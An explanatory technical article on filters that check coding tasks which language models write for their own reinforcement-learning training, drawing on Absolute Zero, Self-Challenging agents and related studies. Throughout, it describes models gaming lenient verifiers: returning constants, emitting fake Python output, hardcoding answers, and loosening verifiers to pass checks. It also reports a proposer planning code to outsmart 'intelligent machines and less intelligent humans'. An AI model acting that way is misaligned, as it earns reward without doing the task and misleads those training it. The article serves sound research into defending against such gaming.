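# Execution-Based Validity Filters for Coding Tasks That AI Models Write for Themselves

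## What a self-proposed coding task is and what its filter must establish

A self-proposed coding task is a programming exercise that a language model writes for its own training. The model attempts the exercise, a program marks each attempt, and the marks are used to update the model. No person reads the exercise beforehand, so it may crash, state a wrong answer, or come with marking code that accepts nonsense. An execution-based validity filter is a set of checks that run the task's code before anyone trains on it and discard the task if it fails.

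### Training on outcomes that a program can check

The underlying method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A model attempts the same task several times. A verifier, which is the code or tests that check the attempts, gives each one a reward of 1 or 0, and the training algorithm makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Many verifiers compare the attempt with a stored output or behaviour, called the answer key.

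In a widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an attempt counts only in comparison with the other attempts at the same task. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, give the formula for the "advantage" of attempt i:

`A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / (std(r_1, …, r_G) + ε)`

Here r_i is the reward of attempt i, G is the number of attempts, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the verifier accepts two attempts out of eight. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted attempt has an advantage of roughly +1.73 and each rejected one roughly −0.58. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

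### Why models write their own tasks

RLVR removes the need for worked solutions, but somebody still has to supply the tasks and the verifiers. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Absolute Zero* that the effort of building large, high-quality task collections may soon become unsustainable as models improve. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) cites Trivedi and colleagues, who reported five months of human effort on data generation alone. Barber and Denain, of the research group Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on training environments. Human authorship doesn't guarantee quality either. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* that people had to check software issues by hand to produce a reliable test set, SWE-bench Verified.

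Self-play gives the job of writing tasks to the model. In the role of proposer it writes a task, and in the role of solver it attempts one. An executor, which is a program or sandbox, runs code for both roles and reports what happened. A typical round goes like this:

1. The proposer writes a task, often after seeing a few earlier ones.
2. The executor runs the task's code, and the validity filter admits or discards the task.
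3. The solver makes several attempts at each admitted task.
4. The verifier marks the attempts. The share it accepts is the task's solve rate.
5. Training updates the solver on its marks and, in some systems, the proposer on a reward that depends on the solve rate.

The proposer and solver often share one network, so an update to either changes the other. Some papers call the proposer a challenger, injector or generator, and *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025) calls the solver an "executor".

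The idea is older than language models. *POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) described a system that invents a task only if its current solver fails on it and a modified solver succeeds. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017), an agent called Alice set a task by performing it, and a second agent, Bob, then had to repeat or undo what she had done. Alice's performance showed that the task was possible, and her reward grew with the extra time Bob needed. *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues, 2021) applied the scheme to robots.

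Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022), in *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, applied invented tasks to programming. Their model wrote a puzzle as a Python function `f` and then a solution `g`, and they kept the pair only if `f(g())` returned true within one second. A model with 2.7 billion parameters solved 7.5% of held-out puzzles within 100 tries. It solved 21.5% after fine-tuning on a million unchecked pairs from a larger model, and 38.2% after fine-tuning on a million checked pairs from the same larger model. These results show that running the code can matter a great deal, but the figures do not carry over to reinforcement learning, because this model learned by imitating solutions, where a wrong solution does direct harm.

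In 2025 several groups put the proposer and solver into one reinforcement learning loop. Some of the systems that *Learning What to Practice* (2026) lists rely on a weaker source of truth than an executor. For example, Agent0 trains its solver on labels from a majority vote among the model's own answers.

### One task, broken in five ways

One small exercise is to return the k-th smallest element of a list of distinct integers, with k counted from 1. For the list [7, 2, 9, 4] and k = 2, the answer is 4.

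Suppose the proposer typed one of the numbers as a string, and the verifier sorts the list to find the right answer. Python cannot sort strings and integers together, so the verifier crashes whatever the solver submits. Now suppose the code runs but the task is impossible, because the verifier uses k = 6 on a list of four and accepts only an element with exactly five smaller ones. If the training code counts a crash as a failure, all eight attempts score zero in both cases, and under GRPO they provide no training signal. The effect can be worse with other algorithms. Zhao and colleagues subtract an average taken over all tasks of one type, so the zeros fall below the average and training pushes the solver away from whatever it tried, including sensible attempts.

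A task whose correct answer varies between runs makes the rewards noisy. Suppose the task draws four new numbers between 1 and 10 each time it runs, but the answer key stays at 4, the answer from the first run. A correct function then matches the key only by luck, and a wrong one can too. Rewards still differ within the group, so the model changes, but in a direction that has little to do with correctness. Training can tolerate a fair amount of this noise. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi report, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions left a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, against 75.9% without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed at 30%.

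A verifier that accepts anything lets a model earn reward without solving the task. If it checks only that the function returns an integer, for example, `return 0` earns full reward. When all eight attempts return integers, they get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. But Zhou and colleagues, in their main self-improvement experiments, train on every accepted attempt, and a model trained that way learns to imitate bad attempts as well as good ones. GRPO also reinforces `return 0` once some genuine attempts fail for another reason, such as a time limit.

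*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied such errors by planting faults in the verifier for an arithmetic exercise. In one run, the verifier accepted answers that were close but wrong. By about training step 50, nearly every wrong answer earned reward, and improvement stalled. In another run, the verifier accepted any output containing the word "python". The models learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result, and their true accuracy fell almost to zero. The verifier's initial error rate did not predict how badly training would go, so a filter that measures only that rate can miss such faults.

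Tests that are weak by accident may be less dangerous than planted triggers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained three families of models on such tests, and the share of wrongly rewarded attempts did not grow in any family. But those test suites stayed fixed throughout training, while a proposer keeps writing new verifiers whose weak spots can change as it learns.

Last, the answer key may be wrong. A proposer that counted from zero would store 7 as the answer for [7, 2, 9, 4] and k = 2. Every correct function would then fail and every function with the same mistake would pass, so training would reward the mistake. This can't happen when the task is to predict what a given program returns, because the program's output is the right answer by definition. But it can when the task is an English sentence with a test attached, because the sentence defines the right answer and the test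 may not match it.

### Four questions that need separate answers

A builder of a filter has to settle four things about each task:

1. Does it run, with the same result every time?
2. Is it solvable?
3. Does its verifier mark attempts correctly?
4. Is it worth learning from?

People often use a phrase such as "the task is verified" to cover all of these questions, but a good answer to one is weak evidence about the others. The broken exercise with the zero-based key runs without error and gives the same result every time. It even appears solvable, because the proposer can attach a reference solution (a program supplied to show that the task can be done) that contains the same mistake, and the verifier will accept it.

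Establishing solvability depends in particular on the verifier. Its acceptance of a reference solution is weak evidence that the task can be solved if it would also accept an empty function. Some filters therefore also require the verifier to reject a failure case, which is a deliberately wrong solution. This check covers only the errors that someone anticipated. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that a finite set of tests does not establish that a program is correct on every input. Similarly, a finite set of failure cases does not establish that the verifier rejects every wrong solution.

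Whether a task is worth learning from depends on the solver as well as the task. Finding the smallest element of a list is a sound exercise, but it is too easy for a strong model. Systems usually use the solve rate as a proxy, favouring tasks whose rate falls inside a pass band, a range above zero and below one. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes the solve rate as an easy-to-obtain signal of suitable difficulty that does not establish how much training on the task would help. The solve rate also counts wrong solutions as successes if the verifier accepts them. Wei and colleagues give the example of a test that passes at random with a fixed probability. Such a test can put a worthless task inside the band.

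### Two kinds of marking error

Errors in marking come in two directions, and the literature borrows its names for them from medical testing.

| | Verifier accepts (reward) | Verifier rejects (no reward) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt does what the task asks | True positive | False negative |
| Attempt does not do what the task asks | False positive | True negative, or false negative if the task was impossible |

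Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, define the terms narrowly. A false negative is a correct answer that the verifier rejects, and a false positive is an incorrect answer that it accepts. Zhou and colleagues use "false negative" more broadly, for any attempt that earns no reward although the solver did nothing wrong, such as when the task is to return an order that does not exist. The broader definition suits self-proposed tasks better, because the proposer can get the task wrong as easily as the verifier can. Because the definitions differ, false-negative figures from different papers may not measure the same thing.

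Gupta and Joshi summarise a verifier with two error rates, ρ⁺ for the share of incorrect attempts it accepts and ρ⁻ for the share of correct attempts it rejects. If the errors fall at random, they scale the training signal by J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that, on a given task, wrong solutions die out if J is above zero and take over if J is below zero, while training drifts if J is zero. A verifier that accepts everything has ρ⁺ = 1 and ρ⁻ = 0, so J is zero. An incorrect answer key makes ρ⁻ equal to 1, so J can only be zero or negative, and practice on that task tends to make the solver worse.

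This arithmetic assumes that errors are random. It fails when they are systematic, because a model can learn to produce whatever triggers them. Egashira and colleagues found that systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, while systematic false positives could hold performance down or destroy it. In one example of false negatives, the verifier rejected correct answers in a common format, and the model learned to avoid that format.

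A rising reward curve does not show whether this is happening. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that, for a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct response, the complete training record (every response, mark and gradient) has the same distribution whether or not some of the accepted responses are wrong. Telling the two cases apart requires information about correctness from outside the verifier. Execution-based filters try to supply some of that information before training starts, and three systems do this in different ways.

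Absolute Zero, by Zhao and colleagues, admits a short Python program with an input if the program runs safely and returns the same output when run again. Zhou and colleagues' Self-Challenging agents practise on tool-use tasks whose verifier accepts a reference solution and rejects several failure cases. In Self-play SWE-RL, by Wei and colleagues, the proposer plants a bug in a real code repository, and the filter admits the bug if tests that passed on the original code fail on the altered code.

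## Checking that a program runs and gives one answer: Absolute Zero

Absolute Zero needs the least filtering of the three systems because its proposer never supplies an answer. The executor runs the proposed program and uses its output as the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues started with one example, a function that returns its input unchanged, and the model wrote every later task.

### One program, three kinds of task

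Each task comes from a triplet (p, i, o). Here p is a Python program, i is an input, and o = p(i) is the output that the executor recorded. The solver sees part of this material and has to supply the rest. One program in the paper replaces each number in a list according to a table and adds up the results. In shortened form:

```python
def f(numbers):
    table = {0: 2, 1: 3, 2: 1, 3: 0, 4: 4}
    return sum(table[n] for n in numbers)
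```

On the input [1, 2, 3] it returns 3 + 1 + 0 = 4. A program like this can serve in three types of task:

- In a deduction task, the solver predicts the output. It sees the program and [1, 2, 3], and should answer 4.
- In an abduction task, the solver finds an input. It sees the program and the output 4, and should give a list that produces 4.
- In an induction task, the solver writes the program. It sees several inputs with their outputs and a short message, and should write a function that reproduces them.

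For deduction and abduction, the proposer sees six earlier triplets and writes a new program with one input. For induction, the training code picks a program the filter has already accepted, and the proposer writes new inputs for it (ten in the paper's example) and the message.

Every admitted task of these types has at least one correct answer, provided the program is deterministic. The executor's output answers the deduction task, the proposer's input answers the abduction task, and the original program answers the induction task. The answer may still be impossible to find in practice. For example, if p computes a cryptographic hash, no solver could work backwards from the output to an input that produces it.

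### The checks in order

The executor first runs the program on the proposed input. The proposal fails if Python raises an error or the program returns nothing. The function above would fail on the input [5], because its table has no entry for 5. The model is also prompted to write programs that finish within ten seconds. A builder has to enforce this limit in the executor, because a program that loops forever never raises an error.

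The next check forbids fifteen modules and module attributes. Some are banned to protect the machine, such as `subprocess`, which starts other programs. Others, such as `random`, `time` and `datetime`, are banned because they can make a program's output change from run to run. Banning `hashlib` and `bcrypt` also removes the easiest way to write an abduction task that nobody can solve, though a proposer could still write a hash function by hand.

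A list like this gives weak protection. Zhao and colleagues name `shutil`, which can delete whole directories, as an example of a restricted package, but their printed list omits it. It also omits `secrets` and `uuid`, two standard modules that can produce random values. They describe running the program before checking its modules, but a harmful program has done its damage by then, so a builder should scan the code first. For safer execution, they recommend a separate sandbox service.

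The filter can also reject good programs. Under the prompt's rules, the proposer may not use the forbidden words in any form, even in comments. If the filter searches the program's text for those words, it will reject a good program over a comment such as "process one item at a time".

The last check runs the program a second time and requires the same output. Zhao and colleagues built an example by hand that shows how a correct answer can be marked wrong when a program is random. The program takes a completed Sudoku board and blanks out 51 of the 81 cells at random. The solver has to recover a completed board from the partly blank one. A 14-billion-parameter model found a correct board, but the normal marking rule for abduction would almost certainly have rejected it. Under that rule, the program is run on the solver's board and the two outputs are compared, and the chance of blanking the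 same 51 cells again is about one in 10²². The filter would have discarded this task anyway, because the program imports `random`.

When a proposal fails a check, the training code treats it as badly formatted and gives the proposer a reward of −1. An admitted task earns a reward that depends on its solve rate. The filter therefore keeps bad tasks out and also trains the proposer to write tasks that pass it.

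### How the executor marks attempts

For deduction, the executor compares the solver's answer with the stored output as Python values, not as text. The sets {1, 2} and {2, 1} therefore match, but so do 1, 1.0 and True, which means a solver can earn reward with an answer of the wrong type. If the marking code evaluates any expression while the task's program is loaded, a solver can submit a call to `f` and have the executor compute the answer, so a builder should accept only plain values as answers.

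For abduction, the executor runs the program on the solver's input and checks whether the output matches the expected one. The solver's input doesn't have to match the proposer's, because several inputs can give the same output. In the example above, [1, 2, 3], [1, 2] and [4] all produce 4, so all three earn full reward.

For induction, the executor runs the solver's program on every example, but the solver has seen only half of them. In the number-replacement task, the first five examples are:

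| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| [0] | 2 |
| [1, 2, 3] | 4 |
| [4, 1] | 7 |
| [2, 1, 0] | 6 |
| [3, 0, 2, 4] | 7 |

If the solver could see all ten examples, it could write ten `if` statements, each returning the stored output for one input, and earn full reward without finding the rule. With half of the examples hidden, such a program fails on the first unseen list, [1, 1, 1], whose output is 9. A solver that guesses the form of the rule can recover the table in the original program, because the five visible examples give five equations in five unknowns with exactly one solution. In other tasks, the examples may not determine the rule as well, and a wrong program that happens to match all ten still earns reward.

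### What happens to an admitted task

An admitted triplet goes into a buffer of past tasks even if it earned the proposer no reward. The buffer therefore keeps deduction tasks that every attempt solves, or that no attempt solves, along with the useful ones.

The buffer supplies the examples that the proposer sees before writing a new task and the programs for induction tasks. It also fills up the solver's batch when the proposer has produced too few valid tasks. A bad task that passes the checks can therefore reappear in later batches and serve as an example for new tasks. Zhao and colleagues draw examples from the whole buffer with equal probability. They also tried favouring recent tasks and saw signs of collapse.

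### What two runs can detect

Zhao and colleagues define a deterministic program as one that, for any given input, gives the same output on every run. To save computation, they approximate this by running the program twice on one input.

Consider a program that gives its usual answer nine times in ten and one particular other answer the rest of the time. Two independent runs agree if both give the usual answer or both give the other one, so the program passes with probability

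`0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82`

Ten runs all agree with probability 0.9¹⁰ + 0.1¹⁰, or about 0.35. The same formula gives the chance of passing for other programs:

| Chance of the other answer on each run | 2 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.50 | 0.002 | below 0.001 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

Extra runs quickly expose a program that varies often, but they do little against rare variation.

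The damage from such a program depends on the task type. In deduction, only about 1.2% of the admitted copies (0.01 out of 0.82) would have the unusual answer as the key, so a solver that predicts the usual answer nearly always earns the reward. In abduction, the executor runs the program again to mark each attempt, so it rejects a correct input about one time in ten.

Induction is affected most, because its answer key contains ten outputs. If the executor records each from a single run, the probability that all ten are the usual answer is only about 0.35. Otherwise at least one example contradicts the rest, and a solver that finds the right rule gets no reward. Running the program twice on each input would usually catch the problem, since the program would pass all ten checks with probability 0.82¹⁰, or about 0.14. The paper is inconsistent about whether Absolute Zero does this. Its text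 applies the full validation procedure to every new input, which is what a builder should do, but its pseudocode lists only the syntax check at this step.

A second limit is that a program can be stable on the proposed input but unstable on others. For example, it might return the letters of short words in alphabetical order but those of longer words in an order that changes between runs. The program passes if the proposer supplies a short word. This does no harm in deduction, which uses only the proposed input, but an abduction solver may choose a long word, and an induction task may include several long words.

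A third limit is that the two runs are not independent, because the printed code loads the program once and calls `f` twice in the same Python process. Python converts strings to numbers called hashes, using a random seed. According to *Command line and environment* in the Python documentation, these hashes stay constant within one process but are not predictable between separate starts of Python. LWN, a news site about free software, explains that the order of elements in a set depends partly on these hashes.

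The expression `"".join(set("planet"))` has this problem because it joins the letters of a word in set order. Two calls in one process give the same string, so the program passes. A new process may order the letters differently, because the stored answer depends on the hash seed of the process that produced it. A program that returns the set itself avoids the problem, because Python ignores order when it compares sets.

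The remedy is to run the program in a new process each time, with a different seed. This also exposes a program that saves its first answer in a global variable and returns the saved copy on the second call. Fixing the seed with Python's `PYTHONHASHSEED` setting makes the output repeatable, but the solver still has to guess an order that it cannot work out by reading the program.

The comparison can also reject programs that always give the same answer. A program that always returns `float("nan")`, Python's "not a number" value, fails the check because that value is not equal to itself. A program that returns an object of a class it defines can fail too, since Python by default treats two such objects as different even when their contents match. The prompt allows custom classes, so the filter may reject some sound programs that use them.

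### Programs that pass but make poor tasks

One abduction proposal in the paper is described as rebuilding a matrix from a "jumbled" list, but the code uses only the list's length and never reads its elements. The stored output came from a list of length 20, and any other list of that length, such as twenty zeros, gives the same output. The solver only has to work out the length, which is a much smaller task than the description suggests.

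Zhao and colleagues found a more systematic case when they tried to make tasks harder by combining programs. In half of the proposals, they asked the model to build a new program f on top of one to three earlier programs, and they discarded any result that did not use all of them. The model often wrote an f that returned the output of an earlier program g unchanged, so f(g(x)) = g(x). Such a program runs, is deterministic and uses g, but it adds no difficulty.

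Absolute Zero suggests, but does not test, a rule that f(g(x)) must differ from g(x). A proposer could satisfy this rule by adding 1 to the result. The rule could also reject useful programs, such as a sorting function whose test input is already in order.

Zhao and colleagues found that some global variables, which a program defines outside its function, revealed the correct answer, particularly in abduction tasks. For example, a program might define `example = [1, 2, 3]` above the function and then use that same list as the proposed input, so the solver can copy it.

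Induction tasks have an even more direct channel, because the filter doesn't check the proposer's message. The prompt forbids including the program itself but allows a description of what it does. In one printed example, the proposer tells the solver to sort a list, multiply each element by a number that depends on its position, and add up the products. This describes the whole program, so the solver only has to translate it into Python. In the number-replacement task, by contrast, the proposer describes only the input and output types and asks the solver to find the rule. A proposer could also write a false message, and the filter would not catch it.

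Other proposals may be hard only because the code is confusing. During training of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the proposer generated a plan for an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted" function whose output would be hard to deduce. The plan's stated aim was to outsmart "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues present this as a safety concern. It also illustrates a limit of the checks, which a convoluted program can pass as easily as an interesting one.

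### Removing the hints made training worse

Global variables in the proposed programs could leak answers, so Zhao and colleagues wrote a procedure to remove these variables. Removing them noticeably reduced performance in self-play. They offer two explanations. First, the proposer had no information about the deletion, but its reward depended on the edited program, so the reward was a poor measure of the program it had written. Second, a solver may learn even when the answer is visible, because it still reasons its way to that answer. They compare this with STaR, an earlier method in which a model is given the correct answer and practises writing the reasoning that leads to it.

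Absolute Zero also tried removing comments and docstrings (descriptions inside the code), because these sometimes explained what a function did, but performance fell significantly. The paper's explanation is that comments let the proposer pass hints to the solver, and that some tasks are too hard without them. The final version strips comments and global variables only from the first batch of programs, which the model writes before training starts.

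These two drops don't show that leaks help training, because both procedures changed a program after the proposer had written it, and the resulting mismatch between program and reward could explain them. Deleting global variables could also break programs that need them, for example to store a constant. A fairer test would reject the whole program if it leaks, so that the penalty applies to what the proposer wrote. Until someone runs that test, the practical lesson is to measure the effect of a clean-up step before relying on it.

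Zhao and colleagues tried a fourth task type, in which the proposer writes a program that crashes and the solver predicts the kind of error. They also tried extra rewards for complex or varied programs. Neither change clearly improved results. Filling the first buffer with problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, raised coding scores early on, but they levelled off at about the same point as without those problems, and mathematics scores were lower.

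### Results on small models in 2025

Zhao and colleagues presented Absolute Zero at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. They tested their models on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average percentage scores before and after training. The overall score is the mean of the coding and mathematics averages.

| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
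| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |

The larger Qwen coder models gained more than the smaller ones. The models improved at mathematics even though they practised only on code. The trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 1.8 points above the best comparison model of its size, which had trained on 57,000 curated problems.

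Some of the tests are very small. The 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination has 30 problems, so the 7-billion-parameter coder model's rise from 6.7% to 20.0% means it went from two correct answers to six. Not every score rose; the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B fell from 73.2 to 71.3 on HumanEval+, a coding benchmark.

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, examined what kind of improvement this was. They used the Absolute Zero code with the 3- and 7-billion-parameter coder models and measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained models did better than the original models when k was small and slightly worse when k was large, though the difference at large k was not statistically significant. Chae and colleagues conclude that self-play mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions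 they could already produce before training.

### Which parts of the system matter

To find out which parts of the design contribute to the gains, Zhao and colleagues removed some of them and retrained Qwen2.5-7B:

| Version | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Deduction tasks only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| No induction tasks | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
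| Proposer sees no earlier tasks | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
| Only the solver trains | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |

Every removal lowered the mathematics score by 2.4 to 6.4 points, while coding scores changed by at most one point. Training the proposer helped less than having all three task types. Every version kept the same validity checks, so the table doesn't show how much the checks contribute.

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) ran the missing comparison on a similar system. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, to predict the output of Python programs it had proposed. Their filter admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With the filter, accuracy on held-out problems rose from about 0.14 to 0.71. Without it, the system admitted any proposal it could parse, and accuracy fell to 0.002, even though the solver's reward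 still came from real execution.

In the unfiltered run, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on hash seeds, on how Python displays decimal numbers, or on side effects. Pu and colleagues argue that these ambiguous programs made the reward uninformative. A second experiment supports this explanation. They built a small language with fifteen operators in which every valid expression gives exactly one integer. In this language, removing the filter did not cause a collapse as long as the solver's reward came from real execution. The two unfiltered runs with this reward ended at accuracies of 0.50 and 0.58, close to the untrained model's 0.53, while the corresponding filtered run reached 0.61.

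The filter helped even when the solver's reward was much poorer. In one version, the solver earned reward for agreeing with its own other attempts, whether or not they were right. Its accuracy still reached 0.67 with the filter, but fell below 0.01 without it because the attempts settled on the same wrong answers.

This is strong evidence for the filter as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the determinism check. Removing the filter let in programs that crash as well as programs whose output varies, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the second run. Measuring that would take a third version that runs each program only once. The comparison also covers only one task type and one small model.

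Pu and colleagues also tested filters that let some failing programs through, using the solver that earned reward for agreement. Its test accuracy was 0.674 with a strict filter, 0.668 when 5% of the failing programs got through, 0.651 at 20%, and 0.004 at 40%. Letting 5% through barely changed test accuracy, but it widened the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on training tasks from 0.16 to 0.44. A builder who watches only a benchmark could therefore miss the problem.

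These thresholds are rough. In another run, Pu and colleagues kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then allowed a 5% leak. That model's accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 when the filter stayed strict throughout. The same leak had done almost no harm when it was present from the start.

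## Checking that a verifier tells right from wrong: Self-Challenging agents

Each task in Absolute Zero is about a program, so it can use the executor's output as the right answer. A request to return a thermostat to a shop has no such output, so someone has to define a completed return and write code to check for it. In Self-Challenging agents, the proposer does both, so the filter has to test the verifier as well as the task.

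Zhou and colleagues designed the system for agents, which are language models that work through a job in several steps and call software tools. Most of the paper's examples come from the retail part of TauBench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The solver talks to a customer played by a second language model and uses about 15 tools to look up or change records in the shop's database.

### The four parts of a task

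The proposer starts by using the tools itself. It looks up a customer and that customer's orders, because nobody can complete a task built on an invented order number. It then writes a task in a format called Code-as-Task, which has four parts:

- The instruction describes who the customer is and what they want. It goes to the model that plays the customer, which passes on the details during the conversation.
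- The verification function is the verifier. It is a Python function that inspects the database after an attempt and returns true or false.
- The example solution is the reference solution, a series of tool calls that should satisfy the verifier.
- The three failure cases are series of tool calls that come close but should not satisfy it.

One task in the paper asks for the return of a smart thermostat, with the refund going to a PayPal account. In shortened form, its verifier is:

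```python
def evaluate():
    order = get_order_details("#W7895761")
    return (order["status"] == "return requested"
            and order["return_items"] == ["4983901480"]
            and order["return_payment_method_id"] == "paypal_3820631")
```

### One return request in the filter

The filter runs the reference solution and then calls the verifier, which must return true. It also runs each failure case, and the verifier must return false every time. One of the paper's failure cases for the thermostat has the wrong item number. Suppose the other two send the refund to the wrong account and return an extra item:

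| What the filter runs | What the verifier must return |
|---|---|
| Return item 4983901480, refund to PayPal | True |
| Return item 4983901481, refund to PayPal | False |
| Return item 4983901480, refund to a gift card | False |
| Return item 4983901480 and a lamp, refund to PayPal | False |

A builder should reset the database before each run. Otherwise the return made by the reference solution would still be in the database when the filter tried a failure case, and even a sound verifier would accept that case.

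When a check fails, the proposer gets the error message and can revise the task. The proposer's weights stay fixed, so training cannot teach it to exploit the filter, whereas it could in Absolute Zero. Revision still creates some pressure to exploit the filter, because a proposer whose solution has failed can pass the check by either repairing the solution or loosening the verifier.

The builder also has to decide what to do when the verifier crashes on a failure case. Another verifier in the paper reads the first returned item without checking that a return exists, so it may raise an error if there is none. Treating every crash as a rejection would hide such bugs. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for model-written verifiers, records crashes separately from rejections.

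### Most proposals fail

Zhou and colleagues measured how many proposals from Llama-3.1-8B survived as they added checks:

| Checks | Share kept | Proposals needed per kept task |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier runs | 47.7% | 2.1 |
| It also accepts the reference solution | 9.5% | 10.5 |
| It also rejects every failure case | 5.2% | 19.2 |

The proposer had to write more parts for the later rows, so the added check is not the only cause of the drop from one row to the next.

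A filter this strict takes a lot of compute. Generating the retail tasks took 32 hours on eight A100 graphics processors, compared with 24 hours for the solver's attempts and 3 hours for training. Using fewer tasks may not be a good way to save compute. In a separate environment where agents use tools for calculations, training on 200 tasks slightly lowered test scores, and 400 tasks gave only marginal gains. With 800 tasks, scores rose steadily as the solver made more attempts at each one.

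### What hand-labelling found

To see whether the extra checks improved the tasks, one of the authors read 50 retail attempts for each version of the filter and judged whether the reward was right. They did the same for tasks from Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE), an earlier system in which the proposer writes only an instruction and a language model judges the attempts. The work took eight hours. (An appendix mentions 200 attempts per version, which is probably the total for all four.)

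PAE produced many false negatives because its tasks were often ambiguous or impossible. Adding a verifier that merely had to run helped only slightly. In one such task, the verifier looked up an order that did not exist.

Requiring a passing reference solution removed many impossible tasks and substantially reduced false negatives, but false positives rose. Some verifiers were so lenient that they accepted attempts in which the solver did nothing. Adding the failure cases eliminated false positives from the sample, although many false negatives remained.

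Finding none in 50 attempts doesn't rule out a rate of a few percent. The attempts also came from a model that had not yet trained on these tasks, and a trained model may learn to exploit a gap in the verifier that the untrained one never hit. The labeller could see the verifier's code and its mark, which may have influenced some judgements.

### Why requiring a passing solution favours lenient verifiers

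The paper includes an example of a lenient verifier. A customer wants to exchange a steel water bottle for a glass one, and the verifier checks only that the order's status is "pending (item modified)". The reference solution passes, but so would an exchange for any other item.

Zhou and colleagues report that overly lenient verifiers were a small share of the original proposals, and that checking the reference solution increased that share. A lenient verifier accepts the reference solution even when it is wrong, so tasks with lenient verifiers pass this check more often than tasks with sound ones.

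In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 proposed tasks, 100 have verifiers that accept anything. The other 900 have sound verifiers, but the proposer is weak and supplies a passing solution for only 45 of them. The check keeps all 100 lenient tasks and those 45 sound ones, so the share of tasks with lenient verifiers rises from 10% of the proposals to 69% of the tasks available for training.

In general, if L is the share of proposals with a verifier that accepts anything, and s is the chance that a reference solution satisfies a sound verifier, the lenient share after the check is

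`L / (L + (1 − L) × s)`

With L fixed at 10%, the result depends heavily on how good the proposer is at solving its own tasks:

| Sound tasks that come with a passing solution (s) | Lenient share after the check |
|---|---|
| 5% | 69% |
| 20% | 36% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 11% |

The problem is therefore worst for weak proposers. Llama-3.1-8B completed only 8.9% of TauBench's retail tasks before training, although a proposer has the advantage of choosing its own task and exploring the database first.

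In the invented batch, the filter discards all 100 tasks whose verifiers accept anything, because those verifiers also accept the failure cases. The 45 sound tasks remain as long as their failure cases really are wrong. If the proposer writes a correct solution as a failure case by mistake, a sound verifier will accept it and the filter will discard a good task. We therefore cannot work out exactly how many verifiers were lenient using the fall from 9.5% to 5.2% in the real figures.

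### Wrong solutions that three failure cases miss

Failure cases are less likely to catch a verifier that accepts only some wrong attempts. If it accepts a fraction q of them, and the three failure cases are a random sample of wrong attempts, the chance that it rejects all three is (1 − q)³. A verifier that accepts half of all wrong attempts therefore passes 12.5% of the time, while one that accepts a tenth passes 73% of the time. The true pass rates are probably higher, because the same model writes the verifier and the failure cases. If it leaves the payment method out of the verifier's checks, it may well leave it out of the failure cases too.

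The choice of cases matters as much as their number. In the water bottle example, a failure case that does nothing and one that cancels the order would both leave the wrong status, so the lenient verifier would reject them and appear correct. Only a case that exchanges the bottle for the wrong item would show that the verifier is too lenient.

The example in the paper's retail prompt has a similar weakness. It gives the proposer two failure cases for an exchange, and both use the wrong new item. The second also charges the wrong card. A verifier that checks the item but ignores the card would reject both. To test whether a verifier checks the card, a failure case must be correct in everything except the card.

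A failure case that uses a made-up identifier can also be redundant. If the return tool rejects an item number that isn't in the order, the database doesn't change, so the case tests the same thing as doing nothing. A better case would return a different item that the customer bought.

Yin and colleagues use a wider range of wrong solutions, with 4,993 test cases for 222 tasks, or about 22 per task, including the valid ones. Their categories suggest several cases for a retail filter:

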